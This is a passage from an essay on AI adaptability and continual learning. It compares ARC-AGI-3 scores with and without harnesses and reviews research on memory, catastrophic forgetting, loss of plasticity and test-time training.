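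So the adaptability behind the 99.9 per cent belongs to the model together with its memory. Neither would get far alone, and the same is true of a person. The case is different when a harness contains a strategy that people devised after seeing the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a version of one public game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0 per cent with or without it. The designers of that harness did much of the adapting, as the owner of the greenhouse robot does when reprogramming it for each new pest. Testing whether a harness works on unseen games is a reasonable way to tell these cases apart, and Astra's harness passes because its score comes from the private set.

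Some harnesses fall in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. This is general advice, and the model still has to discover the rules. But Zeng and colleagues reported their own score, and only on public games, where *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even replaying human moves can score 100 per cent.

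The gap remained in the newest results. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the provider's harness and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 per cent, so the models' ranking depends on the harness.

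### Keeping what the system has learned

Sutton's fourth premise concerns much longer periods than a game. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a measure of whether a system can store new long-term memories. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, using a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories.

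Those scores are from 2025 and describe models without the memory files that many products now include. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this kind of substitute, arguing that developers were using very long inputs to make up for the missing ability and that a real solution might need a component whose parameters keep changing with experience.

In continual learning, a system keeps learning while it is in use. The main obstacle is that new learning can destroy old learning. Suppose a tiny network calculates its output as a × x + b × y, with a and b both equal to 1. It correctly gives 2 when x and y are both 1. It must then learn to give 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Training on this example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when y is 0. The network then gives 4 for the old example. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would fit both examples, but the new example provides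 no information about b.

One remedy is to keep practising the old examples. Another, which Shevlin and colleagues mention, is to lock the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. Locking a in the tiny network would prevent it from learning the new example, but larger networks have more parameters left to change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Ordinary training lowered its score on the old questions by 89 per cent. Changing only the small set of memory parameters most specific to the new facts lowered it by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

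Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, with a new pair of kinds in each of a long series of tasks. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network achieves. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time prevented most of the decline.

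Some systems do change their parameters in use. In test-time training, a program adjusts a model's parameters using the few examples in a new puzzle before the model answers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this method reached 53.5 per cent on the first ARC test in 2024, and that the next year's winner used it on the second test and scored 24 per cent. By December 2026 the winning score on the second test was 91.25 per cent, which Faisal credits partly to "test-time adaptation". But entrants typically discard the adjusted parameters after each puzzle, so the learning does not last, unlike a memory file, which is kept without changing the parameters.

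### Whether learning still marks intelligence

If learning requires a lasting change in parameters, Astra adapts to unfamiliar games without learning, and learning is not necessary for adaptability. If in-context learning counts, Astra supports the connection between learning and adaptability. The second definition seems better, because a system's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed, and an observer who could not look inside Astra would have no doubt that it was learning the game. Block's machine would also pass a purely behavioural test, but that matters little for judging real systems.

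Changing parameters is poor evidence of intelligence by itself, since the model that lost 89 per cent of its score on old questions was changing its parameters a great deal. A failure to learn is also weak evidence against intelligence, because the cause may lie in the software around the model. Someone who saw only Sol's first results might have concluded that it could hardly learn from experience, but its harness was discarding much of that experience.

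Success over twenty minutes is also weak evidence of success over a year. A clock repairer who learned as fast as the novice but forgot everything overnight would impress anyone who tested him for an afternoon. A year later, he would still need someone to show him the same faults unless he kept good notes, and some repairs depend on a feel for the spring that he could not write down.
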